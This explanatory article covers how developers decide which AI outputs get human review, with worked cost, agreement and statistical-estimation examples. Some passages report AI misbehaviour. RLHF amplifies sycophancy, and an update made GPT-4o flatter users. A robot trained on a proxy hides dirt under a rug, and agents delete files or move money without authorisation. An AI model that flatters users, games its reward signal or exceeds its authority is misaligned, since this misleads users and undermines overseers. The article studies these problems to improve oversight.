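# Deciding which AI tasks get fresh human judgments

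## Human judgments and the labels that stand in for them

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to judge the models' outputs. A person reads an output and records a verdict, called a label, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Developers use labels to train models, to measure their performance, and sometimes to decide whether to release a particular output. But models produce far more than people can read, so most outputs get a label from a cheaper substitute or no label at all. Developers therefore have to choose which outputs to have people judge.

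OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sorts conversations by work task, such as correcting errors in software or summarising support tickets. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks in the chat product, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The top ten's share had dropped to 19% by February, partly because coding work had moved out of the chat product, according to Anthropic's March update (2026). A developer that collected human judgments on only its ten most common tasks would miss about four-fifths of the conversations in the February data.

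Competent judges are slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites advertised rates of up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $400 for civil rights attorneys.

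At an hour each, a hundred comparisons on each of 3,000 tasks would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working full time for a year. At the software engineers' rate, that would cost $36 million for one version of one model, and a hundred comparisons estimate a win rate only to within about ten percentage points either way. Most tasks are quicker to judge than GDPval's, so the actual cost would be lower, but still far too high to pay at every release.

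Even buyers with enough money cannot get judges' time at short notice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 and takes some six weeks to deliver, and he expects buyers to throw out much of the early work while they refine the instructions. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding judges weeks in advance.

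### Four sources of labels

A developer can get a label for an output from four places. The examples below all concern a tool that summarises support tickets.

| Source | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human judgment | A person judges the current model's output on the task in question | A supervisor reads this morning's ticket and its summary, and fails the summary for omitting a refund request |
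| AI label | A model judges the output in place of a person | A language model receives the same ticket, the summary and a checklist, and returns a pass |
| Reused label | A person's earlier verdict, on an older model or for another purpose | Ratings that staff gave last year to the previous model's summaries |
| Transferred judgment | A verdict on one task inferred from people's labels on another | A model trained on people's ratings of meeting summaries scores the ticket summaries |

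Each of the three substitutes for fresh human judgments needs checking. An AI judge, which is a language model that produces labels, may have different standards from a person's. A reused label describes outputs that the current model no longer produces, and a transferred judgment depends on good work on one task resembling good work on another. Lambert reports that developers prefer labels on outputs from the current family of models because different models behave differently, though he concedes that there is little documented evidence for this. He also notes that many new teams skip human data and use AI labels or somebody else's trained scoring model.

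Fresh human judgments can be wrong. On GDPval, two experts comparing the same work agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained for the purpose agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and it is much faster and cheaper. The lower agreement may be a small sacrifice, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements lean in one direction. Two experts may disagree because their tastes differ, whereas the grader may consistently rate longer documents higher. How much such a bias matters depends on how the developer uses the label.

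### How comparisons train a model

Training is the least intuitive use of a label, because the people who supply the labels never see most of the outputs their labels affect. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the classic account, describes how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
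2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 separate pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the winners. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The assistant then answered about 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

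Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, the question is who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person chose that answer. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the second answer scores higher than the first, but doesn't directly teach it a fact about South Africa.

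The standard formula for turning scores into a predicted choice is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no absolute meaning: a "winning" answer can be bad, as long as the alternative was worse.

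In the last step, developers also penalise the assistant for drifting far from the model it started as. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' preferences, and as Liu and colleagues point out, an assistant trained only on its scores may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. OpenAI could repeat steps 2 to 4 with comparisons of the newer model's answers, though in practice most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through step 4.

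### What a wrong label does

Suppose an AI judge checks 1,000 ticket summaries, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. It fails 45 of the good ones and passes 30 of the bad ones. How much those 75 mistakes matter depends on how the judge's verdicts are used.

If the developer is measuring the model, the mistakes mostly cancel. The judge passes 885 summaries, so the developer measures a success rate of 88.5% when the true rate is 90%. Having the judge label more summaries would not close that gap, because it comes from the judge's error rates and not from chance. The gap also changes as the model improves. If 99% of the summaries were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be about 94%, so a nine-point improvement would appear to be about six points.

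If the judge is deciding live cases, so that a summary goes out only when it passes, its errors don't cancel out. Thirty bad summaries reach the support staff, and holding back 45 good ones does nothing for a customer whose refund request has vanished. But each error affects only one case, once, and the harm it does depends on that case.

Training can amplify a small error. If the 30 bad summaries that passed have nothing in common, their effects on the reward model will mostly average out. But if they all end with a confident, invented resolution, the reward model may learn to score such endings highly, and the assistant will write more of them.

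Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process described above, and sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.) In an idealised version of the final training step, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before this step, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest and makes no other distinction. After training at β = 1, the model agrees about 40% of the time. At β = 3 it agrees 83% of the time, although the labels are no more biased, because the developer trained harder on them.

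The same formula implies that optimising against a reward model cannot amplify agreement with mistakes if the starting model never agrees with them, and that it reduces such agreement wherever the reward model prefers the honest answer. Shapira and colleagues tested when agreement rises and when it falls, using factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or challenge. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers drew increasing numbers of candidate answers and kept the top scorer, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The preference for agreeing answers is therefore not rare in the public reward models, though commercial developers' private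 ones may be better or worse.

OpenAI had encountered this problem in a live product the year before. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

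Those clicks were fresh human judgments by real users on current outputs, but the users were judging something other than what OpenAI cared about. OpenAI's standing tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and has since said the release was the wrong call. A few skilled people had noticed a problem that didn't show up in a much larger number of cheap labels, which is a strong argument for deciding carefully how to use experts' time.

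### Where the problem comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of training an AI when its real goal takes too long to evaluate every time. In its example, an office-cleaning robot's real goal is that the user would be happy with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training run. The designers instead use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that signal may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

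The proposed remedy was to stretch a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few detailed evaluations with many quick ones. The robot would receive its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the designers would still judge it on all of them. The robot would also have to learn when to trust the quick evaluations. In one version, the scored attempts are chosen at random. In another, which the paper describes as more interesting, the robot requests scores where they would teach it most, an approach known as active learning.

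A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that something like this worked. Its systems learned to control simulated robots and play Atari video games from people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched ones trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

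To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. They wrote that the ideal would be to choose pairs by the expected value of the information, meaning how much an answer was likely to help, but they left that to others. The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, one system playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

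Human judgments can now cost far more than the ones Christiano and colleagues collected. Their contractors needed no expertise and took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. Using the US minimum wage, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, or less than a cent each, against $25 for the computing. They concluded that further savings on human labels were hardly worth pursuing. An hour-long comparison by a software engineer at today's advertised rate costs more than ten thousand times as much as one of those labels.

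They also had one task at a time, and could check their results against a game's true score. A developer with thousands of tasks and no true score has more to settle, roughly in this order, since each answer feeds into the next:

1. Which tasks the models perform, and what an uncaught error on each one costs.
2. How closely AI labels match fresh human judgments on those tasks.
3. Whether old labels still hold for the current model, and whether judgments from one task carry over to another.
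4. Which source of labels each task should use by default.
5. What one more human judgment on a task would be worth.
6. How to divide the available hours of judgment between tasks.
7. Which cases within a task people should look at.
8. How to audit the work that nobody reviewed, without giving the reviewers more than they can judge well.

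## Listing the tasks and costing their errors

To assign people to the tasks where mistakes do the most damage, a developer needs a list of what its models do and a rough idea of how much harm an error would do in each task.

### How finely to split tasks

Usage categories such as Anthropic's are a good place to start, but a single category can cover work with very different risks. A developer should split a task when its parts differ in how serious errors are, how often they occur or what expertise reviewers need, and the difference would change how much review each part gets. "Medication questions" is too broad because a wrong answer about an infant's dose is much riskier than one about whether to take ibuprofen with food. Splitting ticket summaries by product line probably wouldn't change how much review they get.

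Splitting a task leaves less evidence about each part. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured this on a multinational's purchasing records, which cover about 1.6 million events. Describing each point in the process only by the current activity gave 42 categories. Adding details such as the type of item, the sum involved and whether a person or a system was acting gave 668. At that level of detail, 1.7% of next-step decisions were of a kind that occurred fewer than 50 times in the whole log, and 12.5% were of a kind that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. A developer with a few hundred human judgments would run short much sooner. It is usually better to start with broad tasks and separate out only the small parts where an error could do grave harm.

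### What to record

Each task on the list needs six entries:

- how many outputs the model produces in a month
- what share of them are wrong, preferably from people's judgments of a random sample
- what an error costs if nobody catches it before someone uses the output
- how likely someone is to notice the error later
- whether anyone can undo the harm
- who bears it

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar list. When the European Commission adds to the uses that the law treats as high-risk, *Article 7* requires it to consider factors including how widely the AI is used, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether they can opt out. The Commission must also consider how reversible the harm is. Developers could copy the law's rule that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

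Later detection can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose tests and colleagues catch 95% of a model's faulty code changes after it submits them, at $2 each, and the other 5% reach customers and cost $62 each. The average cost of an error is

0.95 × $2 + 0.05 × $62 = $5.

If the company cut back on testing and the share caught fell to 80%, the average would rise to $14, although the model would be no worse at coding.

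A company's accounts don't reliably show harm to other people. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave wrong guidance about bereavement fares. The airline was later held liable, but without that ruling the customer would have borne the loss and the airline would not have recorded it.

### Ranking four tasks

Here are one month's figures for an invented company.

| Task | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Cost per error | Monthly loss |
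|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket summaries | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40,000 | $0.50 | $20,000 |
| Refund decisions | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 |
| Code changes | 200,000 | 3% | 6,000 | $5 | $30,000 |
| Medication questions | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |

Ticket summaries rank first by error rate and medication questions rank last, but ranking by monthly loss reverses the order. Medication questions produce about 0.1% of the errors but 74% of the loss.

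Dividing each loss by the number of outputs gives the most that checking a random output could save, on average, by catching an error: $25 for a medication answer, 80 cents for a refund decision, 15 cents for a code change and 2 cents for a ticket summary. At $30 an hour, two cents buys about two seconds of a reviewer's time. A judgment can be worth far more if it helps improve the model, but a large expected loss does not by itself make a label valuable, because the developer may learn nothing new from it.

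### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The $40 average for refund errors combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose approving an invalid claim costs the $30 paid out, and rejecting a genuine one costs $60 in lost business and staff time. If two-thirds of the errors are wrong approvals, the average is $40. But the company can't use that average to work out how sure it should be that a claim is invalid before rejecting it.

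The standard answer comes from cost-sensitive classification, the study of sorting cases when some mistakes cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid. Approving it has an expected cost of $30 × p, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $60 × (1 − p). Rejection is cheaper when

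60(1 − p) < 30p, or p > 60 / (60 + 30) = 2/3.

The general threshold is R / (R + A), where R is the cost of a wrong rejection and A is the cost of a wrong approval. It is 50% when the two costs are equal and falls as A increases relative to R.

Medication answers have a much lower threshold. Suppose holding back a good answer costs $10 because the person has to wait for a pharmacist. Then the company should hold back any answer with more than a 10 / 5,010 chance of being wrong, or about one in 500. One in 200 answers is wrong, so the average answer is over the threshold. Releasing it costs $25 in expected harm, while holding it back costs about $10. Unless an AI judge can reliably pick out safer answers, a pharmacist should see all of them.

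So far, correct decisions have cost nothing. When they do have a cost, Elkan's full formula subtracts it:

threshold = (R − a) / ((R − a) + (A − r)),

where a is the cost of rightly approving and r is the cost of rightly rejecting. This is where it matters whose losses count. If the company counts its honest customers' money as well as its own, a genuine refund merely moves $30 from one to the other, so a is zero and the threshold stays at two-thirds. If it counts only its own money, every approved refund costs it $30, so a is $30 and the threshold drops to one-half. The company would then reject claims that were more likely to be genuine.

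A developer also has to measure all costs from the same starting point. Elkan cites a widely used dataset on German bank loans that gets this wrong. It sets the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, for the lost profit, and the cost of refusing a bad one at 0, but the bank has the same money after refusing either customer. The mistake leaves the bank's threshold unchanged at one in six, but it distorts the total costs, which a developer uses to rank tasks.

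An average cost per task is a stopgap, because costs vary from one output to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains it $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if it wasn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

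These thresholds all assume that the probabilities are right. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases roughly correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding their cut-offs by experiment. Cut-offs for an AI judge's stated confidence also need to be found this way.

### Rare and irreversible harm

The $5,000 cost of a wrong medication answer is also an average, and it may be misleading. Suppose 1,999 out of every 2,000 wrong answers do no harm and the other one costs $10 million. The average is still $5,000. At 50 errors a month, the company should expect a disaster about every 40 months. It has a 74% chance of getting through its first year without one, in which case it would have no recorded losses from medication errors that year.

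Finding an error later also helps less when the harm is permanent. A company that discovers it wrongly refused a refund can pay it the next day, but discovering a fatal dose can't reverse the death. People therefore have to review such outputs before anyone acts on them. The same goes for AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives examples such as deleting files, making private data public and moving money without authorisation.

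One remedy is to enter a very large cost. This keeps everything in a single calculation, which is convenient if people broadly agree on what the harm is worth. But a figure chosen only because it is large outweighs everything else on the list. At $5 million per error, medication questions would account for $250 million a month, against $90,000 for the other three tasks combined, and the company would have almost no reason to review anything else. The threshold for holding back an answer would fall to about a one in 500,000 chance of error, and nobody could show that an answer was that safe. If two tasks both had invented costs, their order would depend on which figure was larger.

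The alternative is to set a minimum level of review regardless of the cost estimates. For example, a pharmacist might read every answer about children's doses before it goes out, plus 200 random answers to other medication questions each month. The company would then allocate its remaining hours using its honest cost estimates. A minimum is the better way to handle irreversible harm because it still protects people if the cost estimate is badly wrong, and it doesn't distort the comparison between the other tasks.

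Someone still has to choose the minimum, and they can easily do so out of habit. Calculating its cost per error found is a useful check. If a pharmacist's check costs $6 and one answer in 200 is wrong, reading every answer costs $1,200 per error found, assuming the pharmacist misses none. Spending that much is reasonable if an error costs $5,000 but wasteful if it costs $50.

Pal and Bhattacharya's framework allows both remedies. It hands a step to a person if there are too few past examples, if the next action is ambiguous, or if the money at stake exceeds a limit. The money limit works as a minimum because the software's confidence can't override it. The framework also includes a cost formula that adds a fixed penalty for each error the software makes alone, and a user could set that penalty very high.

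A minimum works only if people check properly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. A small minimum that reviewers can check carefully is better than a large one that they click through.

### When the costs are guesses

Most of these costs are guesses, so the ranking is partly a guess too. Ranking by error rate relies on a worse guess, that every error costs the same and volume doesn't matter. A company can also estimate some costs from records. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001) describes work with Zadrozny on decisions where both the probabilities and the costs have to be learned from data. A company could do this for refunds, where it has a record of every payment and complaint, but it would have much less to go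 on for medication questions.

For the costs that are still guesses, the developer can test whether a large mistake would change the ranking. The table below changes one cost at a time by a factor of ten and keeps the other three fixed.

| Task | Loss and rank if its cost is a tenth | Loss and rank if its cost is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket summaries | $2,000, fourth | $200,000, second |
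| Refund decisions | $4,000, fourth | $400,000, first |
| Code changes | $3,000, fourth | $300,000, first |
| Medication questions | $25,000, third | $2,500,000, first |

Medication questions stay in first place in five of the eight tests. They lose it if medication errors cost a tenth of the estimate, or if refund or code errors cost ten times the estimate. The next step is to find the figures at which the ranking changes. Refunds overtake medication if a wrong medication answer costs less than $800, if a wrong refund decision costs more than $250, or if some combination of smaller changes to both figures has the same effect. Code changes take first place if a code error costs more than about $42.

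These questions are easier than the original ones. An average of $250 is hard to believe for refund decisions if a typical claim is for $30. The code figure needs a closer look because a single bad outage could push the average past $42. For medication, the company could ask pharmacists to review a few months' errors and estimate the harm, as long as they also consider rare disasters that those months may not include.

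The order of the other three tasks is much less certain. The losses from refunds and code changes differ by only a third, so the company should treat them as tied. A tenfold mistake in one cost cannot reorder two tasks whose losses differ by more than a factor of ten. If both costs could be wrong by that much in opposite directions, the order is safe only when the losses differ by more than a factor of a hundred, and no pair in this example does.

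The error rates need the same test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, people who checked 200 medication answers would have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

### How Facebook ranks posts for review

Social media companies had to ration human review long before chatbots were common. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that orders posts for reviewers by how widely they are spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to break the rules. Previously, the company said, reviewers took reports in the order they arrived. The software may remove a post that it rates as nearly certain to break the rules, and it sends less certain cases to people.

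Meta, Facebook's parent company, listed the same three factors in a 2024 account of its content review, which is separate from its risk reviews of new products. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts users had reported. Many of those posts were harmless or only mildly harmful, and the reviewers' decisions often did little to improve the software.

Severity, spread and likelihood correspond roughly to how much harm an error does, how many people it affects and how probable it is. Multiplying the three would give an expected loss, though Meta gives no formula for combining them. Facebook also doesn't choose posts for human review strictly by expected loss. The posts most likely to break the rules can skip review, because a reviewer would usually only confirm what the software had already concluded.

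The three factors also measure only the harm from leaving a bad post up, not the harm from removing a good one. A developer would have to add the latter before using a similar ranking for refunds or medication answers. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither gives figures on how much harm the ranking prevented.

### Legal minimums in the European Union

The AI Act will require some human oversight of high-risk systems, regardless of a developer's cost estimates. National Law Review's examples include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

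The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the main duties in the law as amended. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
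- interpret its outputs correctly
- ignore or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

None of this sets how many outputs people must check, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

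According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk as the law defines it.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the law lists by area, such as employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first date was originally August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

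The invented company's ticket summaries and code changes would probably fall outside these rules, but its medication tool could fall under them if it counted as a medical device. The company should set aside the legally required hours before dividing up the rest. It shouldn't assume those hours are enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

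## Testing AI labels against human judgments

A company that needs an error rate for every task may be able to get most of them from an AI judge. It has to test the judge on each task separately, because one that works well on ticket summaries may be useless on medication questions.

### Running the test

People label a random sample of the current model's outputs, and the company compares their labels with the AI judge's labels for the same outputs. The sample has to be random because the judge may do well on typical outputs and badly on the ones that customers complain about, or the reverse. The people have to label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, because some of them would go along with those verdicts and make the agreement rate too high. They should also see the same material as the judge, or some disagreements will only reflect differences in what they were shown.

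Take the ticket-summary judge described earlier, which fails 5% of good summaries and passes 30% of bad ones. A random sample of 400 summaries would typically give these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| People fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The judge agrees with people on 370 of the 400 summaries, or 92.5%, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 360, or 90%. The two error rates are much more informative. The judge wrongly fails 18 of the 360 good summaries (5%) and wrongly passes 12 of the 40 bad ones (30%). Missing 30% of bad summaries may be acceptable when each miss costs 50 cents, but the same rate would be alarming for answers about medication.

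The 30% figure also comes from only 40 bad summaries, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 45%. For medication questions, where one answer in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 400 would contain about two wrong answers, too few to estimate what share of them the judge misses. The company could add some deliberately wrong answers to the test, though invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. For tasks with scores instead of passes and fails, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, derives a bound on how many human labels a test needs.

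Once the company knows the two error rates, it can correct the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 88.5% of all summaries, and let b be the share that are really good. Then

0.885 = 0.95b + 0.30(1 − b), so b = 0.90.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that its result is sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates when there are few human labels. If the judge really passes 45% of bad summaries, b is 87%, and if it passes 18%, b is 92%.

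### How closely people agree with each other

Human labels contain mistakes too, so a second person should label part of the sample without seeing the first person's verdicts. A rough calculation turns GDPval's agreement rates (71% between two experts, 66% between the automated grader and an expert) into accuracy. Suppose each comparison has one correct answer out of two, and everybody's mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability a agree when both are right or both are wrong:

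a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, so a is about 0.82.

A grader that is right with probability g agrees with such an expert at the rate

0.82g + 0.18(1 − g) = 0.66, so g is about 0.75.

The five-point gap in agreement therefore implies a gap of about seven points in accuracy. A perfect grader would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. These figures are optimistic if the experts share misconceptions, since they would then agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Where experts differ in taste, there may be no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

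People agree much less on some tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. One researcher's preferences between proposals matched those of others 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

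Discussion alone didn't help, and afterwards researchers agreed with people outside their own pair 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence, and to about 80% when that researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points out of five. The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals that meet both conditions. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the recorded preference on those pairs 77% of the time.

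The best AI model they tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test is poor at ranking models, but the gap between Fable 5 and people is probably real. The 77% figure for people combines scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

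A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of each side's best performance, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A company can fix misreadings with a second look, address factual differences by using narrower specialists, and settle differences in values by deciding what it wants from the task. Buying more labels before settling those differences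 would mostly give it a more precise average of conflicting opinions.

The test also showed that the model judges gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question.

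### How high agreement can hide a large bias

Companies often use an AI judge to find out which of two models is better, but a high rate of agreement with people is only a weak guarantee that the judge will pick the right one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement rate r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The error is largest when all the judge's disagreements with people are in the same direction.

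Suppose people would pass 90% of model A's answers and 88% of model B's, and the AI judge's labels match theirs on 95% of each model's answers. If the judge's only errors on A are failing answers that people would pass, A's measured score is 85%. If its only errors on B are passing answers that people would fail, B's is 93%. B then scores eight points higher than A, although people would score it two points lower.

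Because the two errors can point in opposite directions, agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by only a few points. To separate two models that are two points apart, the company would need

2(1 − r) < 0.02, or r > 99%,

and it would need that on both models. This is a worst case, and a real judge's mistakes will partly cancel. But the agreement rate doesn't reveal how much they cancel.

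Dorner and colleagues also found scrambled rankings in real data. They scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using an AI judge's answers in place of the official ones. The judge was Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that gets 79% of the questions right. Its ranking of the ten best models on a public leaderboard differed greatly from the correct one.

For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get those same 80 right plus some of the rest. Model A answers 85 correctly. It differs from the judge on five questions, so the judge gives it 95. Model B answers 95 correctly and differs from the judge on 15, so the judge gives it 85. A model loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the better model ranks lower.

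Judges that assess an answer instead of comparing it with their own may do better, but they can still mark down a correct answer that they don't understand. The risk is greatest when a newly released model is better than its judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

A company can keep the judge's large number of labels and use a small number of human ones to remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

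1. The judge labels a large number of outputs, N, and the company takes the average.
2. People label a separate random sample of n outputs, and the judge labels those too.
3. The company calculates how much higher or lower the human labels are, on average, than the judge's labels on that sample.
4. It adds this difference to the average from step 1.

As a formula,

estimate = (average AI label on the N outputs) + (average of human label minus AI label on the n outputs).

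Suppose the true pass rate for 100,000 ticket summaries is 90%, and the judge passes 88.5% of them. In a separate sample of 400, people pass 352 summaries (88%) and the judge passes 348 (87%). Adding that 1-point difference to the judge's 88.5% gives an estimate of 89.5%, which is closer to the true rate than either the judge's 88.5% or the sample's 88%. The judge passed a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual, and the formula allows for this.

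The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge makes it less precise. Its variance, which measures how much it would move around if the company repeated the exercise with new samples, is

Var(AI label)/N + Var(human label − AI label)/n.

The first term is close to zero when the company has many AI labels. The second depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human labels from case to case. With the ticket-summary judge, the variance of the difference is 0.075, compared with 0.09 for the human labels alone, so using the judge makes the estimate somewhat more precise.

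A poor judge can make matters worse. If people pass half of the outputs and a judge that also passes half agrees with them 60% of the time, the variance of the difference is 0.40, and that of the human labels is 0.25. The company would do better to ignore the judge. The usual solution is to give the judge's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = (average human label on the n outputs) + λ × (average AI label on the N outputs − average AI label on the n outputs).

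A weight of one gives the original formula, and a weight of zero uses only human labels. The best weight is about 0.57 for the ticket-summary judge and 0.2 for the judge with 60% agreement.

### How many human labels a judge saves

When AI labels are plentiful, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, AI) + λ² Var(AI)] / n,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two labels move together. This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, AI) / Var(AI). Substituting that weight gives

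Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. The quantity Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) is the residual variance, the part of the variation in human judgments that the judge can't account for. To reach a given precision, the company needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as before, so each one does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 | Work done by each label |
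|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 5.3 |

The ticket-summary judge agrees with people 92.5% of the time, but its correlation with them is 0.61. Using it would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 37% with an unlimited supply of AI labels, or by 34% with ten AI labels for every human label.

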